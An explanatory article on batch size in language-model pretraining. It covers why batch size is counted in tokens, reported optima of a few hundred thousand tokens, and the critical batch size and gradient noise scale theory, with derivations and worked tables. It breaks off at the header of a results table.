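# Batch size in language-model pretraining: why it is counted in tokens, why reported optima lie near a few hundred thousand, and what critical batch size theory predicts

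## What is a batch, and what does its size decide?

Pretraining is the long first phase of training a large language model, in which developers feed it a great deal of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts such text well. Pretraining proceeds in steps. At each step, the training program takes a portion of the text, called a batch, works out how every parameter should change to improve the predictions on that batch, and makes the change once. Developers choose the batch size, and published runs use anything from tens of thousands to tens of millions of words per step.

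Batch size matters because many processors can share the work within a step, but the steps must run one after another. A large batch means fewer steps and, with enough hardware, a shorter run. Past some size it also wastes text, because another million words hardly alters the average change to the model's weights computed from the batch. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) proposed a theory of where this waste begins. It called that point the critical batch size and related it to the gradient noise scale, a measure of how much the computed change varies between examples in a batch. Much of the later work on batch size in language models tests, amends or tries to replace that theory.

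### From text to a gradient

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before training starts. *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial by Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English and puts Dante's *Divine Comedy* at roughly 125,000 tokens. The training program packs the tokens into sequences of equal length, often between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens.

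At each position in a sequence, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Researchers report the average over tokens as "the loss", and a lower loss means better prediction.

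The gradient is a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly, so a small move of all the parameters in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Ideally the gradient would come from all the text there is, but that would take a pass through the entire dataset for a single move. Training uses an average over a batch instead:

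$$g_B(\theta)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, ℓᵢ for the loss on item i, and B for the number of items in the batch. If the items are independent random draws, this average equals the true gradient in expectation and its variance is proportional to 1/B, as McCandlish and colleagues set out.

In the plainest method, stochastic gradient descent, each step subtracts the batch gradient times a multiplier η, the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. Language models mostly use a variant, AdamW. The rule that Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, give for it amounts to changing the parameters at each step by

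$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\left(\lambda\theta+\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}\right)$$

Here m̂ and v̂ are running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the square root of v̂ rescales each parameter's update separately, so a parameter whose gradients are usually small still moves a useful distance. The term λθ is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step.

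### One step on many processors

Data parallelism splits the sum in the batch gradient across processors. Each processor holds a full copy of the model and computes the gradient for its own share of the batch. The processors then exchange and average these gradients, and all of them apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

Avesani and colleagues work through an example with eight graphics processors (GPUs) and a batch of 524,288 tokens. Each GPU has memory for 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 32,768 tokens at a time, so it runs two rounds and adds up the gradients from both before exchanging them with the other GPUs. Adding up gradients over several rounds is called gradient accumulation. A single GPU could compute the same update, apart from rounding error, in sixteen rounds, but it would take longer.

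The batch size is therefore not limited by what one machine can hold. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists four factors that usually determine it: sequence length, the number of sequences a device processes at once, the number of accumulation rounds, and the number of data-parallel workers. The largest model in *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian-first language models, has 6 billion parameters, and each GPU could process only one sequence of 2,048 tokens at a time. With 256 accumulation rounds per step, its developers still reached a batch of 2,097,152 tokens, which works out to only four GPUs.

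The term "mini-batch" is used in two senses. Avesani and colleagues use it for the share of data that one device processes in one round. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, use it for all the data that goes into one update. Only the second sense matters for learning, because the parameters don't change until the update.

### The same tokens in fewer steps

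Call the total number of tokens processed in training the token budget, D, and the number of updates S. With a constant batch size B in tokens,

$$D = B \times S$$

Training on ten billion tokens takes 20,000 steps with a batch of 0.5 million tokens, or 2,500 steps with a batch of 4 million. Every Neurograf model was trained on about 131 billion tokens, so where the developers halved the batch to 1,048,576 tokens, they doubled the run to 125,000 steps. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models that were each trained on 6.3 trillion tokens in their first phase, one with 512 sequences per step and the other with 1,024. The second took 1.5 million steps, so the first must have taken twice as many.

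The amount of arithmetic hardly changes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the program computes the gradient. For a model with N parameters the total is

$$C \approx 6ND = 6NBS$$

The batch size B affects the compute formula only through BS, the batch size times the number of steps, which equals the total number of training tokens D. Training a model of one billion parameters on ten billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations whether the run has 20,000 steps or 2,500. The formula leaves out the parameter update, which happens once per step, but the update takes at most a few dozen operations per parameter, compared with three million per parameter to compute the gradient for a batch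 of half a million tokens.

Batch size determines how much of the work has to wait for other work. Shallue and colleagues express training time as the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. In an idealized system, where processors are plentiful and communication between them takes no time, a step takes equally long at any batch size, so only the number of steps affects the duration. At one second per step, the run with 20,000 steps lasts five and a half hours. The run with 2,500 steps lasts 42 minutes but needs eight times as many processors, so both runs use the same number of processor-hours.

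The drawback of a larger batch is that all its gradients are computed at one setting of the parameters. Eight small steps allow seven corrections that a single step with a batch eight times as large does not, because each small step starts where the last one ended. If the parameters would hardly have moved over the eight small steps, the gradient would hardly have changed either, and one longer step does the same job. Otherwise, the large-batch run misses corrections that it could have used.

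Two sets of measurements near the budget of the example show how much batch size affects the loss. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training on 10.4 billion tokens with the learning rate tuned for each batch size. The best loss stayed within 0.001 for batches from 256,000 to one million tokens, and within 0.004 at two million, so taking an eighth as many steps barely changed it. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model of 610 million parameters on about 12 billion tokens, tuned the weight decay at every batch size, and found the lowest loss, 2.563, at 252 sequences per step. The loss rose to 2.637 at eight times that batch, 2.891 at 32 times, and 2.579 at a quarter of it.

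### Optimal, critical and fastest

People who ask for the "right" batch size may have any of three quantities in mind, and the answers can lie far apart.

The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed model and a fixed token budget. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, make this exact. Let R(N, D, B) be the best loss that a model of size N can reach in one pass over D tokens with batch size B, after optimal tuning of all the other optimizer settings. Then

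$$B_{\text{opt}}(N,D)=\arg\min_B R(N,D,B)$$

Tuning matters because, without it, a sweep over batch sizes may only show which size happened to suit the learning rate the experimenters started with.

This definition concerns token efficiency, meaning how few tokens a run needs to reach a given loss, and not training time. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the constant batch size that gives the lowest loss on a fixed token budget also reaches that loss with the fewest tokens. If another batch size reached it with fewer, training on the remaining tokens would lower the loss further, so the first batch size would not have been optimal.

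The critical batch size is the size beyond which enlarging the batch saves too little time for the extra tokens it requires. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) state the underlying hypothesis that, up to some batch size and with a suitable change of learning rate, the loss after a given number of tokens stays roughly the same, and that above that size it gets worse. In practice the loss worsens gradually, so researchers have to choose a threshold, and a critical batch size is hard to use without knowing which one they chose. Zhang and colleagues set it where a run needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling from the optimal batch would give. Bergsma and colleagues follow the 2018 theory and set it where the run needs twice the minimum number of tokens. Merrill and colleagues branch off short runs from a partly trained model and accept a rise in loss of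 up to 0.01.

Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the critical batch size is never below the optimal one, and between the two a developer can shorten the run by training on a few more tokens. Papers don't always keep the two terms separate. Kaplan and colleagues labeled their estimate of one to two million tokens, for the largest models they could train, the "optimal batch size", though it is based on the critical batch size. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, listed Kaplan and colleagues' corresponding formula in a table beside rules fitted to the lowest loss. The theories behind the two sizes also conflict. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that the standard equation for the critical batch size implies an optimal batch of one, whereas the optimum measured with AdamW is well above one and grows with the token budget.

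Batch size also affects how fast the hardware processes tokens, regardless of how well the model learns from them. A GPU does many multiplications at once and sits partly idle when it gets too few. On the single GPU that Avesani and colleagues measured, a small model processed 65,000 tokens per second with one sequence at a time and 105,000 with 32. At those speeds, ten billion tokens would take 43 hours and 26 hours respectively. *Chopper* (2025), a study of inefficiency in training, found throughput about 30% lower with one sequence per GPU than with larger batches.

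These figures concern the share on each device, and gradient accumulation lets the full batch be set separately from that share. The two are less independent in a big cluster. A thousand GPUs with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens each process 32.8 million tokens in a single round, so a smaller batch requires using fewer GPUs, running them below full speed, or dividing the model among them. The hardware doesn't set an upper limit either. *Automatically Planning Optimal Parallel Strategy for Large Language Models* (2025) derives that total training time for a given amount of data keeps falling as the full batch grows, and concludes that the batch size must be chosen according to how much randomness the gradient needs.

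### Small optima, large runs

Published sweeps often find an optimal batch size of a few hundred thousand tokens. Li and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters on 2 to 100 billion tokens, with batches from 32,768 to about 4.2 million tokens. In one of their grids, the loss was lowest at 393,216 tokens and changed little at nearby batch sizes. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports an optimum of 262,000 tokens for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but that model trained many times on the same one billion tokens, which seems to favour smaller batches.

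Developers of large models use much larger batches. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports a batch of 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 100.6 million, about 256 times the optimum in Li and colleagues' grid. At that optimum of 393,216 tokens per step, the 45 trillion tokens of the DeepSeek run would have taken 114 million steps, or more than three and a half years at one step per second, which is why nobody trains such a model with so small a batch. This doesn't settle whether the large batch raises the loss, or whether the optimum moves into the tens of millions when the training budget is hundreds of times larger than in the sweeps.

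## Why is batch size counted in tokens?

Some papers give batch size in tokens and others in sequences. A count of sequences leaves out how much training signal each one carries. The model makes a prediction at every position, all in a single pass, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens supplies about 1,024 loss terms. For n sequences of T tokens each, the loss on the batch is

$$L=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\ln p(x_{i,t}\mid x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,t-1})$$

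where x with the index i,t is the token at position t of sequence i. The number of items in the average is nT, the number of tokens.

A batch's size in tokens is its number of sequences multiplied by the sequence length. A batch of 512 sequences of 512 tokens each holds 262,144 tokens. The Instella-MoE batch mentioned earlier, with 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, has eight times as many sequences but 64 times as many tokens, or 16.8 million.

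Changing the length of sequences changes the batch size in tokens, even if the number of sequences stays the same. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) compares Adam with Signum, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient. The main runs used 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 524,288 tokens per step. Another test used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, which cut the batch to a quarter, so training on the same 3.2 billion tokens took about 24,400 steps instead of 6,100. Adam's lead over Signum shrank, but the test can't show whether the shorter context or the smaller batch was responsible.

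Formulas can also be misread when their units are unclear. Zhang and colleagues fitted a rule for the critical batch size, B* = 22.91 × D^0.47, where B* is counted in sequences of 512 tokens. For a run on 30 billion tokens, they forecast 2,833 sequences, or 1.45 million tokens. They state that D is in billions, but that would give only about 113 sequences; their forecasts fit if D is in millions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the rule to choose its own batch sizes, but labels the result a token batch size and defines D as total training tokens. Taken literally, these definitions give 1.92 million tokens for the same run, about a third too many. The result is this close only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. Entering D in single tokens instead of millions makes the result about 660 times larger, while leaving out the conversion from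 sequences to tokens makes it 512 times smaller. The paper then subtracts 20% and rounds down to a power of two, which would give 1,048,576 tokens for this run from either the correct or the incorrect figure.

The "M" in a reported batch size can mean 1,000,000 or 1,048,576, which is also written "Mi". *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run whose batch reached 24 Mi tokens, but a chart in the paper labels the same batches "M". A reader of the chart could take the largest batch to be 24 million tokens, when it is 25.2 million.

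### Is a token an independent sample?

The case for counting tokens is weaker than the loss formula suggests. Averaging over more tokens reduces noise fully only when the tokens are independent, and tokens from one document share a subject, an author and a language. If every token in a sequence contributed the same gradient, a longer sequence would not reduce the noise any further, and the sequence would be the right unit.

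A short calculation separates the two cases. Take one parameter, and let the gradient from a single token have variance σ². Suppose that the gradients from any two tokens in the same sequence have correlation r, and that different sequences are independent. The variance of the average is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by the square of the number of tokens. Each sequence contributes T variances of σ² and T(T−1) covariances of rσ², so

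$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar g)=\frac{n\left[T\sigma^2+T(T-1)\,r\sigma^2\right]}{(nT)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{nT}\,\bigl[1+(T-1)\,r\bigr]$$

Without the bracket, this is the variance for nT independent tokens, so dividing nT by the bracket gives the number of independent tokens that would give the same variance as the batch. A sequence of any length is equivalent to at most 1/r independent tokens.

A batch of 524,288 tokens can be arranged as 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens or 128 sequences of 4,096. With r = 0.0001, the short sequences are equivalent to about 499,000 independent tokens and the long ones to 372,000. The noise variance differs by a factor of only 1.34, even though the number of sequences differs by a factor of eight, so the token count describes the batch well. With r = 0.1, the same two batches are equivalent to about 10,100 and 1,280 independent tokens, and the variance differs by a factor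 of 7.9, almost as much as the number of sequences. In that case, if gradient noise determines the optimum, an optimum of half a million tokens found at length 512 would correspond to about four million at length 4,096.

The changeover happens when T is about 1/r. The formula also assumes that tokens at opposite ends of a sequence are as strongly correlated as neighboring tokens. If the correlation fades with distance, the bracketed term stops growing once sequences are long enough, and the token remains the right unit up to a constant factor.

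There is a reason to expect a small r. Suppose that the model's probabilities were exactly right. Given the text so far, the expected gradient at the next position would be

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\nabla\bigl(-\ln p(x)\bigr)=-\nabla\sum_x p(x)=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. The gradients at earlier positions depend only on text that is already fixed at this point, so the new gradient is uncorrelated with all of them, and r is zero. A word that keeps recurring in a document doesn't create correlation by itself, since a good model has seen it in the context and already expects it. What does create correlation is an error that the model repeats throughout a document, for instance in a language it barely knows.

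Islamov, Machacek and colleagues (2026) measured the noise directly in *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods*. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on web text and computed the gradient variance for batches of different shapes. The variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of sequences to the power 0.9, and to the sequence length to the power 1.1. For independent sequences the first exponent should be exactly 1 whatever r is, so the fits seem accurate to about 0.1. The second exponent should be close to 1 if r is tiny and close to 0 if r is large. The measured value of 1.1 rules out strong correlation, at least for this model at the end of its training.

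### Tests at equal token counts

Zhang and colleagues ran the best-known ablation testing whether training itself depends on tokens or on sequences. They trained models of 151 million parameters with context lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and counted the steps each needed to reach a validation loss of 3.24 at a range of batch sizes. All four lengths gave very similar curves.

The overlap supports counting batch size in tokens because this chart's horizontal axis is in tokens, from 65,536 to 4.2 million. Its leftmost point is 128 sequences at length 512 but only 16 at length 4,096. Most of the paper's charts use sequences instead. If this one did too, the same overlap would show that the critical batch size is a fixed number of sequences, and so eight times as many tokens at length 4,096 as at 512.

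The ablation also limits how large r can be. If gradient noise determines where the curves bend, the batch size at the bend should be proportional to 1 + (T−1)r. Even with r = 0.001, it would be 3.4 times as large for length 4,096 as for length 512, or nearly two doublings. However, the ablation covers only one small model and one target loss. It also tests only the effect of enlarging the batch, because each curve shows steps relative to its own value at 65,536 tokens. A context length that needed 30% more steps at every batch size would produce the same curve.

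Islamov and colleagues report losses that allow an absolute comparison. They trained their 124-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens with Scion, an alternative to AdamW, and varied either the number of sequences at length 1,024 or the length of 256 sequences. Pairing runs with equal tokens per step, and taking the best step size for each, gives the following validation losses, all measured on sequences of 1,024 tokens:

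| Tokens per step | Sequences of 1,024 tokens | Loss | 256 sequences of length | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 128 | 3.388 | 512 | 3.463 |
| 524,288 | 512 | 3.377 | 2,048 | 3.379 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 3.407 | 4,096 | 3.422 |

At 524,288 tokens, the gap of 0.003 is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. At about one million tokens, the gap is 0.015, half the increase in loss from doubling the batch from 512 to 1,024 sequences. This could be due to weak correlation or to the validation set, which covers only the first quarter of the positions in a 4,096-token training sequence. The large gap in the top row almost certainly comes from the validation set, since a model trained on 512-token sequences has never predicted a token at position 800.

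The choice of test data matters just as much. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) trained a 144-million-parameter model with batches of one or four million tokens and sequences of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. When the researchers measured every model on the same held-out sequences of 1,024 tokens, the larger batch still lowered the loss, but the apparent gain from longer sequences disappeared. A token late in a long sequence is easier to predict because more text precedes it, so the average loss is lower on longer sequences even if the model is no better.

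Sequence length can also affect what a model learns, and correcting for noise doesn't remove that effect. In *Dataset Decomposition* (2024), a study of training with variable sequence lengths, models pretrained at length 1,024 averaged 48.0 on ordinary benchmarks, compared with 47.0 for models pretrained at 2,048. Changing the learning rate and the position encoding didn't close the gap. By contrast, *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which trained recurrent networks to predict actions instead of text, found that longer sequences gave consistently better results even with the number of actions per update held constant. Neither finding contradicts the variance calculation. If a task depends on events far back, short sequences leave out those events, however many sequences a batch holds.

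### Where the token count misleads

The stated size of a batch can include padding, which is excluded from the loss. Sequences in a batch must have equal length, so a training program may pad short documents. If a batch has 512 sequences of 512 positions, and each holds one document averaging 300 tokens, it contains 153,600 real tokens, 59% of its stated size. With padded documents, the weight of each token also depends on how the program averages the loss. If it averages within each sequence and then across sequences, each token in a 100-token document counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token document.

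Tao and colleagues describe a subtler case in their own software. An optional filter, enabled in their pretraining recipes, removes whole sequences from the loss, but the software still counts their positions when it averages the loss, so the reported value is too low. If the filter removed 1% of the sequences from a batch with a true loss of 2.80, the program would report 2.77. That error is several times the loss differences between batch sizes in the sweep on 10.4 billion tokens described earlier.

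Packing avoids most padding by placing several documents end to end in a sequence. It also changes what T means in the variance formula, because the correlation comes from the shared document. A 4,096-token sequence containing eight unrelated 512-token documents behaves like eight short sequences, but two sequences cut from the same book are not independent when they are in the same batch. The number of packed sequences is therefore a poor measure of the number of independent texts, which is another argument against measuring batch size in sequences.

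Token count is a less reliable measure of batch size when sequences are very long. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced a network design for long inputs, reports training on DNA with 16.8 million tokens per step at every sequence length. A step held 16,384 segments when each was 1,024 tokens long, but only 16 when each was about one million. If r were 0.0001 across the whole length, the batch of short segments would be worth 15.2 million independent tokens and the batch of long ones 158,000. The correlation in DNA may be quite different, but a value that is negligible at ordinary lengths can matter a great deal at a million tokens. Developers who add a long-context phase at the end of pretraining face a milder form of this problem, because keeping the token count constant means fewer documents per step.

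Lengthening sequences to enlarge a batch can also affect performance. Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of reaching the same number of tokens per step, either adding sequences of about 4,000 tokens or extending the sequences to 5,000 and then 6,000 tokens. Performance dropped immediately after the extension to 6,000 and later recovered. They attribute the drop to the change in the training data and advise against extending sequences this way in ordinary pretraining.

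In mixture-of-experts models, some parameters are trained on only part of each batch. Part of each layer consists of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model that Tao and colleagues trained with up to 25.2 million tokens per step has 48 experts and uses four for each token. At the largest batch size, an average expert therefore receives 2.1 million tokens, a twelfth of the batch, and experts that the router chooses less often receive fewer. The remaining parameters, such as those of the attention layers, receive gradients from all 25.2 million.

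If an expert's share of the batch worked like an ordinary small batch, its gradient would be noisier and a lower learning rate might suit it. Tao and colleagues tested this on models with 64 experts, four of them active per token, each trained on 150 billion tokens. One set of runs used the same learning rate everywhere, and the other gave the experts a quarter of the main rate, following a square-root rule. With the main rate tuned for each set, the best loss was 2.873 with the same rate everywhere and 2.878 with the lower expert rate, so the adjustment didn't help, though the difference is small and comes from single runs. One possible reason is that the router tends to send similar tokens to the same expert, so their gradients may be less noisy than those of a random sample of the same size.

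## How does gradient noise limit the useful batch size?

Averaging over more tokens makes the batch gradient less noisy, but training benefits from this only up to a point. McCandlish and colleagues derived this limit by calculating how much one step of stochastic gradient descent can lower the loss when the gradient is averaged over B tokens. The resulting formula has one unknown, the gradient noise scale.

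### The best possible step

Let G be the true gradient, averaged over all text, and g the gradient from one batch. For independent tokens, the 1/B rule for the variance takes this form when there are many parameters:

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=G,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(g)=\frac{\Sigma}{B}$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient from a single token. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one parameter's gradient, and each of the other entries measures how the gradients of two parameters vary together.

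A step moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. For a short step, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

$$L(\theta-\eta g)\approx L(\theta)-\eta\,G^{\top}g+\tfrac12\eta^2\,g^{\top}Hg$$

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It measures curvature, or how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. The middle term is the gain from going downhill, and the last term corrects for the slope flattening or turning upward along the way.

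The batch is random, so the aim is to minimize the average of this expression over all possible batches. Write g = G + n, where the noise n has mean zero and covariance Σ/B. The noise averages out of the middle term, but it appears squared in the last one and stays there:

$$\mathbb{E}[g^{\top}Hg]=G^{\top}HG+\mathbb{E}[n^{\top}Hn]=G^{\top}HG+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Near the bottom of a valley, a random displacement in any direction raises the loss on average, and the trace term measures that increase. A larger batch reduces this term without changing the others.

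The expected loss is now a quadratic function of the learning rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta-\eta g)]\approx L(\theta)-\eta|G|^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\left(G^{\top}HG+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the best learning rate, and substituting that back gives the expected fall in the loss:

$$\eta_{\text{opt}}=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B},\qquad \Delta L_{\text{opt}}=\frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B},\qquad B_{\text{noise}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^{\top}HG}$$

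Here η_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG) and ΔL_max = ½|G|⁴/(GᵀHG) are the learning rate and the improvement that a noiseless gradient would allow, and B_noise is the noise scale. When the batch size equals B_noise, the noise adds as much to the curvature term as the true gradient does, so the best learning rate and the improvement are both half their maximum. A step twice as long as the best one leaves the expected loss unchanged, and a longer one raises it.

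With a single parameter, the curvature cancels, and the noise scale is the variance of the per-token gradient divided by its squared mean. At a noise scale of 400,000 tokens, the standard deviation of that gradient is 632 times its mean. One token therefore gives almost no information about which direction to move the parameter, and it takes an average over 400,000 tokens to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the mean.

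The share of the maximum progress per step is B/(B + B_noise). Progress per token is highest for very small batches, where it approaches ΔL_max/B_noise, and a batch of B tokens achieves a share B_noise/(B + B_noise) of that. The two shares add up to one. For a noise scale of 400,000 tokens they are:

| Tokens per batch | Share of maximum progress per step | Share of maximum progress per token |
|---|---|---|
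| 40,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 80% |
| 400,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,600,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 4,000,000 | 91% | 9% |

Sixteen steps of 100,000 tokens use as much text as one step of 1.6 million. As long as the slope and curvature stay about the same, the sixteen steps lower the loss by 3.2 times ΔL_max, while the single large step lowers it by 0.8 times ΔL_max.

### From one step to a whole run

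Suppose a noiseless step would lower the loss by a certain amount. With batches of B tokens, each step achieves only part of that, so the same progress takes 1 + B_noise/B steps and B + B_noise tokens. Adding this up over a run gives

$$S=S_{\min}+\frac{D_{\min}}{B},\qquad D=D_{\min}+B\,S_{\min}$$

S_min is the number of noiseless steps that would reach the target loss. D_min is the sum of the noise scales at each of those steps, and it is the number of tokens the run would need with very small batches. Eliminating B leaves a hyperbola:

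$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{D}{D_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as B_crit = D_min/S_min, which turns the token count into

$$D=D_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

and the step count into S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B). At B = B_crit both brackets equal two, so the run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. If a target takes at least 10,000 steps and the critical batch size is 400,000 tokens, D_min is 4 billion tokens, and the options are:

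| Tokens per batch | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 110,000 | 4.4 billion |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 5 billion |
| 400,000 | 20,000 | 8 billion |
| 1,600,000 | 12,500 | 20 billion |
| 4,000,000 | 11,000 | 44 billion |

The change between regimes is gradual. The smallest batch in the table uses 10% more tokens than the minimum, and the largest, which is 100 times bigger, takes 10% more steps than the minimum. The "critical" size therefore depends heavily on the threshold chosen. On this curve, the 20% allowance that Zhang, Morwani and colleagues use corresponds to B = 0.2 B_crit (80,000 tokens in the example) if the comparison is with very small batches. The token formula also gives the theoretical optimal batch of one that Schaipp contrasted with measurements.

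The theory makes two claims. The first is that steps and tokens trade off along this hyperbola. Anyone can test this by training to the same loss at many batch sizes, then fitting S_min, D_min and B_crit to the results without measuring gradient noise. The second is that the fitted B_crit roughly equals the noise scale, averaged over the run. Only the second claim would let a developer predict the limit from a single run.

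### Measuring the noise scale during training

The formula for B_noise contains the Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. McCandlish and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the loss curves equally in all directions, so that H is a multiple of the identity matrix. The curvature then cancels:

$$B_{\text{simple}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

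B_simple is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components, divided by the squared length of the true gradient G. Regardless of curvature, B_simple/B is the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the gradient from a batch of size B, divided by |G|². *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing a batch size to keep this ratio below a fixed tolerance is equivalent to the "norm test" of classical optimization theory.

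McCandlish and colleagues call the assumption of equal curvature unrealistic, and a model with two parameters shows how B_simple can differ from B_noise when the assumption fails. Both parameters have a squared mean gradient of 1. The first has curvature 100 and gradient variance 100,000, and the second has curvature 1 and gradient variance 700,000. B_simple is 800,000/2 = 400,000. B_noise, which weights each parameter by its curvature, is 10,700,000/101, or about 106,000. Swapping the two variances raises B_noise to about 694,000 but leaves B_simple at 400,000.

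To estimate B_simple without computing a gradient for every token, the method in their appendix uses the fact that noise makes gradients longer. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}|g_B|^2=|G|^2+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}$$

Suppose that the measured squared length is x for a batch of b tokens and y for a batch k times as large. This gives two equations with two unknowns, whose solution is

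$$|G|^2\approx\frac{ky-x}{k-1},\qquad \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\approx\frac{kb\,(x-y)}{k-1}$$

Data-parallel training already computes both gradients. One processor's share is the small batch, and the full batch is the big one. If eight GPUs process 50,000 tokens each, and the squared gradient lengths are 9 before averaging and 2 after, then k is 8, |G|² is (8 × 2 − 9)/7 = 1, tr(Σ) is 400,000 × (9 − 2)/7 = 400,000, and the noise scale is 400,000 tokens.

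Because the estimate of |G|² involves a subtraction, small measurement errors can change it greatly when the batch is much smaller than the noise scale. If the same eight GPUs process 5,000 tokens each, the expected squared length is 81 for one GPU's gradient and 11 for the average of all eight. Measuring 9.9 instead of 11, an error of 10%, makes the estimate of |G|² negative. McCandlish and colleagues therefore keep a running average of each quantity over many steps and divide only at the end, because a ratio of two noisy estimates is biased.

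*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method in an open collection of noise-scale measurements from 433 training runs, most of them on four or eight GPUs. Naganuma and colleagues criticize comparing one local gradient with one global gradient because the resulting estimate has high variance. They instead use the gradients from all the processors as separate samples, and send the extra statistics along with the gradients that the processors exchange at every step.

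### What the formula predicts

McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to grow during training because the true gradient shrinks as a model approaches a minimum of the loss, while the variation between examples stays about the same. *How AI training scales* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the work, uses image recognition as an example. A network first learns edges and textures, which appear in most pictures, so a few images contain all there is to learn about them. Later, when it learns to tell cats from dogs, it can use many more images at once before they become redundant.

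"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" predicts larger noise scales on harder tasks, because their examples have less in common. It also predicts smaller noise scales for models that generate images than for classifiers trained on the same images, because each example may give a generator more information.

Model size should have little direct effect on the noise scale, because tr(Σ) and |G|² are both sums with one term per parameter, and adding parameters enlarges both. But a larger model usually reaches a lower loss, which should raise its noise scale.

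The noise scale also depends on the learning rate, so it is less of a fixed property of the model and data than the formula suggests. A high learning rate with a small batch keeps the parameters bouncing high on the walls of a valley in the loss, where the true gradient is large and the noise scale is therefore small. McCandlish and colleagues compare this effect to temperature and found the noise scale to be roughly proportional to B/η, the ratio of batch size to learning rate. With both an image classifier and a language model, they cut η/B by a factor of 16 for a short stretch of training, by lowering the learning rate, enlarging the batch, or both. Each time, the noise scale rose about 16-fold and then returned to roughly its old value.

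Aach and colleagues saw a similar effect in a newer language model, where learning rates 8 and 16 times the baseline changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. When they tuned the learning rate for each batch size, the noise scale followed nearly the same path at every size from 131,072 to 2,097,152 tokens. A measurement from a small-batch run can therefore be used for larger batches, but only if the run uses a good learning rate. Lowering the learning rate during training also raises the noise scale, even if the model has learned nothing new. On ImageNet, a dataset of labeled photographs, McCandlish and colleagues measured a noise scale of 2,000 to 100,000 images in the main phase of training, and hundreds of thousands or millions after the learning rate had dropped.

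### The experiments of 2018

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks. For each batch size they searched for the best learning rate, usually a constant one. They then set a series of performance targets and recorded how many steps and examples the fastest run at each batch size needed to reach them. Fitting the hyperbola to these points gave the critical batch size, which they compared with the simplified noise scale from one well-tuned run. The averages over training were as follows, in images, tokens or game frames:

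| Task | Critical batch size | Noise scale | Noise scale ÷ critical batch size |
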